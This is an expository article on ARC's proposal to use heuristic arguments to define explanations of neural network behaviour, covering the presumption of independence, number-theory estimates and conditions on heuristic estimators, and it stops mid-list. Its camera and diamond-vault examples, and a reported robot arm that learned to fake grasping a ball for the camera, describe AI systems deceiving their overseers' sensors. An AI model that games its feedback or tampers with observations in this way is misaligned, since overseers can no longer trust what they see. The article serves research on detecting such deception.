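# Heuristic Arguments as a Formal Definition of Explaining Neural Network Behaviour

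## What it would mean to explain a network's behaviour

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, proposed heuristic arguments as a formal definition of explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. ARC uses the term "heuristic argument" for a step-by-step derivation of an estimate. Each step is deductive, as in a proof, except where quantities are treated as independent because nobody has yet pointed out a connection between them. Formally defining such explanations is still an open problem. Researchers have to define an explanation for a regularity across many inputs, and they also need a way to decide whether a particular output came about for the reason given in the explanation.

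### Networks and behaviours

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, the input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The results, called activations, become the input of the next layer, which has its own weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) define their networks this way in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their default non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

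A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden activations, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. There are then four equally likely cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
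| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average output is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. This average is an example of a behaviour, which is a measurable regularity in a model's outputs, written as the average of some quantity over a stated distribution of inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* writes the general case as E[f], the mean over a dataset of a function f that combines the model with some property of its output. For example, if f(x) is 1 when a video model predicts a face on input x and 0 otherwise, then E[f] is the share of inputs on which the model predicts a face.

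Relations between outputs fit the same definition. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a language model that produces text in which the words "happy" and "smile" correlate. If A is 1 when "happy" appears and 0 otherwise, and B is the same for "smile", their covariance is E[AB] − E[A]E[B], which is computed entirely from averages. The definition also includes the input distribution. If x₁ were always +1, the small network would have an average output of 2 with the same weights.

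One explanation for the small network's average output of 1 is that training favoured weights with that result. ARC calls this the teleological explanation and looks instead for a mechanistic one, which refers only to the weights and the input distribution. Networks with identical weights behave identically even if they come from different training runs, so the weights alone should be enough to explain the behaviour. The mechanistic explanation here is that when x₁ is −1, neither sum can be positive, so the output is 0. When x₁ is +1, one sum is 2 and the other is 0, so the output is 2. Since x₁ is +1 half the time, the average is 1.

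Nobody can explain a large model's behaviour in this sense. Paul Christiano gives the example of the language model GPT-5.6 in *Returning to ARC*. We can measure how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

### Sampling, proof and readable accounts

Developers learn about large models mostly by sampling, also called Monte Carlo estimation, which means running the model on random inputs and averaging the results. The small network's outputs have a variance of 1, so an average over 100 random runs will typically miss the true value by about 0.1, and an average over 10,000 runs by about 0.01. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. This holds for almost any network because sampling uses only the network's outputs, not its weights. For the same reason, sampling reveals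 little about the weights. Someone who saw only the small network's outputs would learn that half of them are 2, but not that h₁ produces some of these and h₂ the others.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, say that testing on examples is bad at estimating the probability of rare failures, predicting behaviour on new kinds of input, and noticing when a model gives an answer for an unexpected reason. If a model fails on one input in a billion, for example, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no failure. They give a more extreme example, in which it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². On the problem of unexpected reasons, they think that analysing the structure of a computation reveals something about why its average takes the value it does. They connect this with a distinction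 between deductive and inductive arguments, but concede that they cannot make the difference precise.

Formal proof avoids the uncertainty of sampling. A proof system has a verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and either accepts the proof or leaves the statement undecided. The table above amounts to a proof that the average is 1, because it lists every possible input. Listing every input quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows, since a network with 256 two-valued inputs would need a table of 2²⁵⁶ rows. A shorter proof has to use some structure in the weights.

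Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tried this out, with support from ARC, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the resulting trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. The brute-force proof was very long and gave the tightest bound, while the trivial proof that the accuracy is at least 0% was very short and gave the loosest. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure were shorter for a bound of the same tightness, which fits mathematicians' intuition that a shorter proof gives more insight.

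ARC nevertheless thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. Parts of a network interact in a great many ways, most of them incidental to any one behaviour, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in each interaction. These allowances add up and make the bound loose. More generally, it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 0 because they see no reason for any digit to be favoured, but a proof seems out of reach. ARC's view is a judgement based on one small model and extensive experience in mathematics, and it does not show that proofs about large networks are impossible.

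The remaining familiar answer is an account that a person can read. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a network do, has produced many such accounts. In one well-known case, researchers found that an early curve-detecting neuron in an image-recognition network feeds into a later one. The weights between the two seem to explain why the later neuron responds as it does. But ARC points out that another neuron could in principle be an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the early neuron's contribution. Researchers reasonably assume that no such neuron exists unless somebody finds one. They have no explicit rule for when such an assumption is allowed, or for how much confidence should remain after making it.

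The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the meaning of "mechanistically understand" among the field's foundational questions. It raises the questions of how confident researchers can be in an explanation when several descriptions explain the same behaviour, and whether they should expect a unique one. Christiano and colleagues also think some models may not work in a way that people can understand. A heuristic argument is meant to be checkable by machine, like a proof, but with a conclusion that stays uncertain and open to revision, like an interpretability finding.

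### The camera example

To illustrate the problem, ARC has long used the example of a model that predicts what a camera will record. When the model predicts a smiling human face, its internal computation may represent a person in front of the camera and how light will reflect off that person, or it may represent somebody tampering with the camera so that it shows a face. The predicted image can be identical in both cases. People who rely on the model to choose actions that keep humans safe need to know which case they are in, but they cannot tell from the prediction alone.

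ARC also uses a version with a diamond in a vault, where a thief may tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in the diamond's place. Adding sensors helps up to a point. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalls an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to move in front of the camera so that it only appeared to hold the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed this, but a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit whatever gaps remained. Mark Xu of ARC, in an interview with Daniel Filan, describes the limiting case, in which an AI system has interfered with every sensor that humans ever made, and a person with access to all of them still could not tell whether other people were alive.

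If no observation separates the two cases, we can only look inside the model. Neyman argues from intuition that the activations should differ systematically between honest success at a task and successful deception. The small network shows what such a difference might look like. Suppose every input examined so far had x₂ = +1. On those inputs, an output of 2 always comes through h₁. On a new input with x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the output is again 2, but h₁ is zero and all of the output comes from h₂.

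The change is easy to see with two activations. In a large model, almost any new input changes many activations, mostly harmlessly. Neyman criticises the simple method of flagging unusual activations because it treats all directions of variation as equally important, although some influence the output far more than others. We first need an explanation of the familiar behaviour to know which changes matter.

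### ARC's three steps

In December 2022 ARC set out a plan along these lines. Its immediate purpose was to solve "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has in some sense worked out, such as whether the camera is about to show a real person. The plan had three steps:

1. Formalise heuristic argument as a definition of "explanation".
2. Find sufficiently specific explanations for important model behaviours.
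3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour occurs because of a given explanation.

The requirement that explanations be specific comes from the camera example. "The model predicts faces because it learned from footage with faces in it" is true, but it applies equally to the tampering case. ARC illustrates a better explanation with a deliberately oversimplified example, in which a single neuron represents whether a person is in front of the camera. An experimenter could confirm that faces appear in the predicted video when the neuron is active, and that it tends to be active when one would expect a person to be there. An explanation based on this neuron would cover the ordinary predictions of a face but not those caused by tampering. ARC does not expect to find anything this simple in practice. The information might lie along a direction that combines many activations, or in some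 non-linear function of them, and the explanation would then have to identify that direction or function.

At the time, ARC expected significant progress within six months on formalising explanations and on checking instances. It had no comparable argument that finding explanations should be feasible, and called this the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Formalising explanations and checking instances are problems of definition, and they are the subject here. The search for explanations still matters because it tests the definitions. A definition that no explanation of a real network could satisfy would be of little use. People also need a precise criterion for recognising an explanation before they can search for one systematically. Heuristic arguments are one candidate for that criterion. ARC mentioned that causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research,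 might fill the same role in the plan.

The plan does not require an explanation to be short or readable. ARC considers GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and imagines an explanation of the correlation between "happy" and "smile" that itself takes up to 175 billion parameters to specify. No person could read it, but a computer could store it, search for it during training and use it to check new outputs. An explanation can even be larger than the rules of the system it concerns. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, while the explanation of some regularity on the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells.

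ARC does not require an explanation to be understandable to humans, although the word ordinarily implies that somebody ends up understanding. It argues that finding a human-comprehensible explanation is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all, and that solving the camera problem only takes an object that a program can apply to a new input to tell a real face from a tampered camera. This seems right as far as it goes, but ARC acknowledges that an account people find convincing may turn out not to be a valid heuristic argument. In that respect, the formal standard could be more demanding than human understanding.

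If explanations don't have to be readable, they also can't be judged by the reader's sense of insight. ARC has since tried to judge them by prediction instead, and *Competing with sampling* describes how it reorganised its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. A program that makes such predictions needs a rule for the connections its explanation leaves out. Researchers who study the curve detectors can judge for themselves whether a cancelling neuron matters, but a formal definition has to specify what the program should assume about it.

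## The presumption of independence

ARC's rule for the connections an explanation leaves out is to assume that there are none until somebody points one out. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. It applies to two events A and B when we can estimate the probability of each but know nothing about how they are related. The default guess is then

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

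For two numerical quantities X and Y, the default guess is E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y], that is, a covariance of about zero. The rule for events is the special case where X and Y are each 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Without information about how X and Y are related, there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one.

The idea predates ARC's work. The mathematician Terence Tao stated it as two heuristics in a 2012 blog post on the abc conjecture. His "basic heuristic" treats events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. If events do have an obvious correlation and nobody suspects any others, his "advanced heuristic" treats them as independent given whatever causes that correlation. Christiano and colleagues propose no change to either heuristic, but they want a rule that a program can apply without a mathematician to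 judge what is obvious.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but the presumption of independence gives an estimate of how many to expect. By the prime number theorem, a random integer from 1 to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The integer 2 greater has about the same chance. If the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, so we expect about N/ln²N pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, ln N is about 13.8, and the estimate is 5,239 pairs.

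The true count is 8,169, according to *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The estimate is therefore 36% too low, for two reasons.

One reason to revise the estimate is that x being prime and x + 2 being prime are correlated. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2. Since half of all integers are odd, an odd integer near N is prime with probability about 2/ln N. The probability that both numbers are prime becomes ½ × (2/ln N)², or 2/ln²N, which is twice the first estimate of 1/ln²N. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. For one x in three, neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 3, whereas independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The same comparison gives a correction factor for every prime.

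| Prime p | Chance that p divides neither x nor x + 2 | Chance under independence | Correction | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.367 |

The product over all primes converges to about 1.32, which is twice the twin prime constant. This raises the estimate to about 6,917.

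The remaining shortfall comes from using the density of primes near N for every number below N. Smaller numbers are more likely to be prime. Near 1,000 about one number in 7 is prime, and near 1,000,000 about one in 14. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, give the more accurate formula that Hardy and Littlewood conjectured, which adds up the density at each size:

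1.32 × ∫₂ᴺ dt/ln²t

For N = 1,000,000, the integral is about 6,247 and the estimate is about 8,248, within 1% of the true count. The short formula improves slowly, from 15% too low at a million to 5% too low at 10¹⁸. OEIS lists 808,675,888,577,436 pairs for 10¹⁸.

All these estimates grow without limit as N increases. If we also treat different pairs as independent, infinitely many of them are twin primes with probability 1.

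### When a probability of 1 is wrong

The same reasoning gives the same answer for pairs (x, x + 1). Each number is prime with probability 1/ln N, so there should be about 5,239 such pairs below a million and infinitely many overall, again with probability 1. In fact there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. The table's correction for the prime 2 is now zero, so the whole product is zero.

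Christiano and colleagues say a heuristic estimate can be wrong by chance or because it leaves out a connection. They expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but would not be too surprised by none or by several. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If the number of pairs varied randomly around an average of 1, there would be four or more about 2% of the time. The corrections above raise the average to nearly 1.6 and the chance of four or more to about 7%, so some of the surprise came from a connection that the first estimate left out.

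The other way to be wrong, which they call defeasibility, is that somebody may point out a connection that changes the estimate. Jenner (2022) writes in *ARC paper*, his summary of their work, that showing a correlation should lead to a more sophisticated heuristic argument, possibly with a different conclusion. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, not the possibility that the independence assumptions fail. A probability of 1 means that the conclusion is almost sure if those assumptions hold, so someone betting on the twin prime conjecture should not accept unlimited odds, even though its heuristic probability is 1.

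Parity is easy to notice, but some connections are much harder to find. Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The heuristic estimate for n = 3 goes as follows:

1. Fix a and look for solutions with b no larger than a. Then a³ + b³ lies between a³ and 2a³, a range that contains a³ integers.
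2. Exactly a of these integers have the form a³ + b³, one for each b. About 0.26a of them are perfect cubes, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26.
3. If the two properties are independent, a random integer in the range has both with probability (a/a³) × (0.26a/a³) = 0.26/a⁴. Over a³ integers, this gives 0.26/a expected solutions.
4. The sum of 0.26/a over all values of a grows without limit, although very slowly. If solutions for different values of a are independent, at least one exists with probability 1.

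By this estimate there should be about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to 1,000,000. A search up to a million finds none. The heuristic gives that outcome a probability of about 5%, so it is suspicious but not decisive. The real problem is an identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

Each solution therefore produces another, much larger one, without end. This breaks the last step's assumption that each new value of a is an independent chance of a solution. Christiano and colleagues add that, on more careful analysis, every large solution comes from smaller ones through this identity. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew this centuries before Wiles's proof, but it was much harder to find than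 the fact that every second number is even.

Revisions are usually smaller. For n = 4, the expected number of solutions for each a falls off as 1/a², so the sum over all a is finite, and the first estimate is a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Checking the case a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3%, and excluding multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4%. The estimate rises to 1.7% after accounting for how fourth powers and sums of fourth powers both cluster at the lower end of the range, and to 2.2% after accounting for remainders on division by 5. None of these revisions changes the conclusion that a solution is unlikely.

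The heuristic also did better than Euler, who conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The simple estimate is that there are infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. The equation looks much like Fermat's, and nothing in the simple estimate shows that it is right for Euler's equation and wrong for Fermat's.

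### When some connections are known

Once someone points out a correlation, a program needs a new default assumption. Tao's advanced heuristic suggests conditional independence, meaning independence given the known cause of the correlation. For example, the twin prime estimate doubles when the primality of the two numbers is treated as independent given that both are odd.

Christiano and colleagues use the same idea in a problem about points joined by one-way links. They randomly draw as many links as there are points, allowing repeats, and estimate the chance that exactly one link leaves each point and exactly one enters it. Treating these two conditions as independent worked well for many kinds of network, but very badly when a few links were much more likely to be drawn than the rest, because drawing the same link twice violates both conditions. Suppose half of all draws contain no repeat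 and each condition holds 10% of the time. Each condition then holds in 20% of the draws without a repeat. Treating the conditions as independent within those draws gives a joint estimate of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%, compared with 1% if they are treated as independent across all draws.

Conditional independence gives no clear answer when every pair of events is correlated. Suppose three events each happen half the time, and any two of them happen together 40% of the time. If the first and third are independent given the second, all three happen together 0.4 × 0.4/0.5 = 32% of the time. But the same assumption implies that the first and third happen together only 34% of the time, which contradicts the 40% we started with.

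A more general rule, maximum entropy, selects the most uncertain probability distribution that fits everything known, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. If only the individual probabilities are known, this gives ordinary independence. For the three events it gives 35%, which is consistent with all the pairs.

An example from Christiano and colleagues shows what can go wrong without such a rule. X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X with Y is 0.9, as is that of Y with Z, but nobody has worked out the covariance of X with Z. If we presume that it is 0, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square cannot be negative. Given their covariances with Y, X and Z must have a covariance of at least 0.62. Maximum entropy gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average of the square 0.42.

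Maximum entropy is often impractical. A distribution over n yes-or-no events has 2ⁿ probabilities, too many to list when n is large. Suppose we know the joint distribution of every five out of six variables and want the average of the product of all six. A maximum entropy answer exists, but Christiano and colleagues do not know how to approximate such answers efficiently. For some other sets of known facts, no maximum entropy distribution exists. They think the largest difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments, compared with formalising proofs, is extending the presumption of independence coherently. Their own attempt uses cumulants, and it too can give negative averages for squares.

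### Random models of the primes

Number theorists already have something close to a formal version of these arguments. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed modelling the primes as a random set that includes each integer n ≥ 3 with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If a statement is almost surely true of the random set, that is a reason to expect it to be true of the primes.

Mathematicians still use Cramér's model. *Gilbreath's conjecture* (Chase, Hunter and Tao, 2026) applies it to repeated differences between primes. The first row lists the primes in order, and each later row lists the absolute differences between neighbours in the row above. Gilbreath's conjecture is that every row after the first begins with 1. Computers have checked more than 300 billion rows, but there is no proof. The paper replaces the gaps between primes with independent random numbers of the size the model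 suggests, and proves that the corresponding statement almost surely holds from some row onwards. Chase, Hunter and Tao describe this as heuristic support for the conjecture, but they cannot rule out that the real primes produce, for example, a long block of zeros that upsets the pattern.

Like the first twin prime estimate, Cramér's model treats even and odd numbers of similar size as equally likely to be prime, so it wrongly predicts infinitely many runs x, x + 1, x + 2 made up entirely of primes. Andrew Granville's version first removes all multiples of small primes and then makes the remaining numbers more likely to be included. As Banks and colleagues explain, this also changes the predicted size of the largest gap between primes up to x, from about ln²x in Cramér's model to at least about 1.12 ln²x in Granville's. The largest known gaps up to 10¹⁸ reach only 0.92 ln²x, which doesn't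 show which prediction is correct.

Some failures are less obvious. Mathematicians had generally trusted Cramér's model for suitable questions for about 50 years when Helmut Maier discovered in 1985 that it makes wrong predictions about primes in short intervals. Pintz's *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* describes another contradiction with the real primes, which affects essentially all models of this type that use independent random variables.

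Christiano and colleagues want a method that applies more broadly than Cramér's model. From a sample of Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, they estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, but that Cramér's model supports only about 30%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since without a formal standard they could be too easily convinced. They also object that mathematicians decide informally which questions a random model suits and which corrections it needs. If someone may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, they can reach any conclusion by choosing the right property. Christiano and colleagues would rather derive Cramér's model from simpler principles than add it to a long list of accepted assumptions.

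Many heuristic arguments have no random model of this kind behind them. One example is a frictionless table with 15 balls, which all start in the left half and move in random directions at one metre per second. Their positions and velocities make up 60 numbers, whose joint distribution soon becomes too complicated to follow. If we assume the balls are independent, we only need to follow the distribution of four numbers for a single ball, and we find an almost exactly 50% chance that most balls are on the left after 20 seconds. This estimate, too, is defeasible. If all the balls start out moving almost parallel to the line between the two halves, and far enough apart not to collide, they stay on the left for a long time. Such a start is very unlikely, but it accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left over long periods, and the independence estimate leaves it out.

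## Heuristic estimators and the conditions they should meet

The estimates for twin primes and for the pool table use the same presumption of independence, but in both cases a person decided where to apply it. Christiano and colleagues want a program to do this, and they model it on the proof verifier. Their counterpart, the heuristic estimator, is an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a best guess of X, written

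Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

X could be the number of twin primes below a million, a network's average output, or the truth of a statement, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. In the last case, the estimate is a probability.

A heuristic estimator always returns a number, which any new argument may change, whereas a proof verifier returns no answer until it has a complete proof, and that answer is final. Even with no arguments, the estimator has to return a default estimate, Ẽ(X), which may be very poor. One simple default multiplies the probabilities of a statement's parts. It treats "every number has this property" as an infinite list of independent claims, so almost every such statement gets a probability of 0.

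The estimator uses only the arguments it is given and does not search for others. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* compares it to a verifier, which only checks the proof it receives. If X is the output of a program on one input, running the program would give X, but the estimator won't run it unless one of its arguments contains that computation. This restriction is useful if the arguments are supposed to be an explanation. If the estimator could run a neural network and average the results, an accurate estimate would be no evidence that the arguments explained anything.

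### Why one argument is not enough

A verifier needs only one valid proof to settle a question, but an estimator has to consider heuristic arguments together because a single heuristic argument doesn't settle it. For example, the default estimate for the number of twin prime pairs below a million is 5,239. Accounting for parity doubles this to about 10,480, while accounting only for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 3,930. An estimator given both arguments should combine them and return about 7,860.

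Multiplying the corrections is enough here, but merging two arguments can be harder. In the problem about points joined by one-way links, Christiano and colleagues ultimately want to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every point exactly once. Each link has a weight, and a trip's weight is the product of its links' weights. One argument uses the average weight of the links leaving each point, and another uses the average weight of the links entering it. The two estimates can differ greatly and even have opposite signs. Presuming independence once more is enough to merge them. Christiano and colleagues say that if there were no plausible way to merge some pairs of arguments, it would be a serious obstacle to defining an estimator at all.

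### Six conditions

They list six conditions that a good estimator should meet. In the table, Π stands for any list of arguments, and a, b and c are fixed numbers.

| Condition | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | Ẽ(c, Π) = c | The estimate of 7 is 7. |
| Linearity | Ẽ(aX + bY, Π) = aẼ(X, Π) + bẼ(Y, Π) | If the estimates of X and Y are 3 and 5, the estimate of 2X + Y is 11. |
| Respect for proofs | If π proves X ≥ 0, some argument π* gives Ẽ(X, π*, Π) ≥ 0 for every Π | After a proof that X is a square, no further argument can make its estimate negative. |
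| Irrelevant arguments | Ẽ(X, π*, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π) if π* is irrelevant to X | The weather in a simulated city does not change the estimated number of twin primes. |
| Repetition and order | Ẽ(X, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π′) if Π and Π′ contain the same arguments | Pointing out parity twice does not double the twin prime estimate twice. |
| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(XY, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π)Ẽ(Y, Π) if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related | Two apparently unrelated events with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 both happen with probability 1/6. |

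The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are still informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant to X, or when a list of arguments gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. The other four are exact, although respect for proofs depends on which proof system we choose. Respect for proofs, together with linearity, also covers equations. A proof that X = Y gives proofs that X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0, so a linear estimator that respects these proofs must return the same estimate for X and Y.

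Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six conditions, and they don't claim that meeting all six is enough to make an estimator reasonable. Their cumulant-based method, which can estimate a negative average for squared quantities, fails only one of the conditions, respect for proofs.

They also give an example of an estimator they consider extremely unreasonable. Its arguments are proofs that X lies between two numbers. It returns the midpoint of the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound, or 0 if there are no bounds. This estimator respects proofs of bounds, and repeating or reordering them doesn't change its estimate. But suppose that A and B are each either 0 or 1 and have such complicated definitions that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator returns 1/2 for both A and B, which is sensible. It also returns 1/2 for AB, since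 all anyone can prove is that AB is 0 or 1. For the same reason, it returns 1/2 for each of A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B).

Whatever A and B are, exactly one of these four products is 1 and the other three are 0. Their sum is therefore provably 1, and the estimator returns 1 for it. But its separate estimates for the four products add up to 2, so the estimator isn't linear. The presumption of independence would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for each product, and these estimates would add up to the correct total of 1.

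### Valid arguments that make an estimate worse

Christiano and colleagues do not add a seventh condition that every further argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they think even an ideal estimator would fail it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the default estimate for each is 0, so the estimate of A + B + C is also 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise this estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2.

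If B and C behave like coin flips, the proof makes the estimate worse a quarter of the time and improves it otherwise, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. An argument can also worsen the twin prime estimate. The true count is 8,169, and the argument from divisibility by 3 moves the default estimate further from it unless parity is also taken into account.

Someone who chooses which arguments to give a heuristic estimator can bias the estimate using only valid proofs. For example, the sum of a million numbers, each +1 or −1 without any pattern, will typically be within a thousand or so of zero. An arguer who proves the value of every +1 and never mentions a −1 can push the estimate up to about 500,000.

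More arguments would eventually correct this estimate, because the sum is finite. An infinite sum may never settle. One example is

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 at random. The total is finite with probability 1, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator already has, an arguer can still push the estimate as high or as low as they like by revealing more of them.

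Adding an opposing arguer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each f(x) is instead 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it still averages 0. One arguer wants a high estimate and reveals terms where f(x) = 2, and the other wants a low estimate and reveals terms where f(x) = −1. They take turns revealing one term at a time, starting with the largest in absolute value. The first arguer moves the estimate further per turn, and the estimate grows without limit. After a million turns each, it is about 60, although the true sum is typically within about 3 of zero.

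Proven bounds on X don't solve the problem either. If we cap the original sum at −1 and 1, arguers can still move the estimate back and forth between values close to −1 and values close to 1 forever.

A person who knew how the arguments had been chosen could take that into account. If somebody had searched for the strongest argument for a high value and found only a weak one, that would be evidence against a high value. An estimator is given the arguments without being told how they were chosen. Christiano and colleagues still consider its output a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They think the failure to converge is probably limited to badly behaved quantities such as these sums. If cherry-picking could cause the same failure for any quantity, they say, it would call the entire project into question.

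### A test for spurious arguments

An estimator could meet all six conditions and still fail to accept the arguments that mathematicians actually use. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a test based on examples. Each example has a quantity X, an informal heuristic argument about it, and the value μ that the argument supports. The estimator passes if the informal argument has a formal version π such that

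Ẽ(X, π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ

for every choice of further arguments π₁, …, πₙ. Writing out π may be laborious, but it should be straightforward. The estimate then has to stay near μ even if somebody chooses the other arguments to mislead.

How near depends on the example. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If we presume that the output bits are unbiased and independent, and that different inputs give independent outputs, the chance that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is about 63%. Arguments that change this estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find. An argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break such functions.

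The test is an indirect way to rule out spurious arguments, which lead an estimator to a wrong conclusion without revealing any real structure. "Spurious" has no independent definition that a program could check. A bad effect on the estimate isn't enough to identify a spurious argument, because the proof that A = 1 can have a bad effect too. Christiano and colleagues therefore choose examples where a significant revision would be very surprising, and assume that any argument causing one is probably spurious. For twin primes, a large revision would contradict Hardy and Littlewood's formula.

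This makes the test depend on expert judgement about which estimates are secure, and that judgement can be wrong. Suppose someone had put the simple estimate for a³ + b³ = c³ into the test before anyone discovered the identity that turns one solution into another. An estimator would then have had to ignore the identity to pass, even though it is a valid reason to revise the estimate.

An estimator could also pass the test on any fixed list of examples if a programmer wrote the expected answers into it. Christiano and colleagues therefore want it to work on similar examples that its designers haven't seen, and in 2022 they planned to keep a large private set for this purpose. They also mention requiring the estimator to be simple, which would leave no room for a list of answers. They considered the test difficult even within number theory, and believed that any fully precise estimator that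 existed at the time would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, but it learns from truths it has already observed. Given a series of statements φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), ..., it eventually becomes good at predicting φ(n) from the truth of the earlier ones. It could learn to trust heuristic arguments in the same way, after many of them had made good predictions, but it would not recognise a good argument just by examining it. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture after noticing the argument from the density of primes.

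They accept that people may have come to trust heuristic arguments in much the same way, but they aim to write down the rules that such a reasoner ends up following. They likewise say that a neural network trained to predict whether mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but that we would still want to understand what it had learned.

### Results for boolean circuits

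Christiano and colleagues suggest boolean circuits as a simpler setting for the problem. A boolean circuit applies a fixed sequence of operations such as AND and OR to n input bits and produces one output bit. The quantity to estimate is p(C), the share of the 2ⁿ possible inputs on which circuit C outputs 1. In his doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) proved that an efficient estimator can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs in this setting.

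Neyman defines linearity by fixing one input bit at a time. The estimate for C must be the average of the estimates for C with that bit set to 0 and with it set to 1. If we repeat this for every bit, the estimate for C becomes the average of 2ⁿ estimates, one for each input. Respect for proofs applies to linear inequalities, such as p(C) ≤ 1/2 or p(C₁) ≤ p(C₂). He leaves out some kinds of proof because 1/2 is still a reasonable estimate if we can prove that p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3 but have no idea which.

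The algorithm has four steps:

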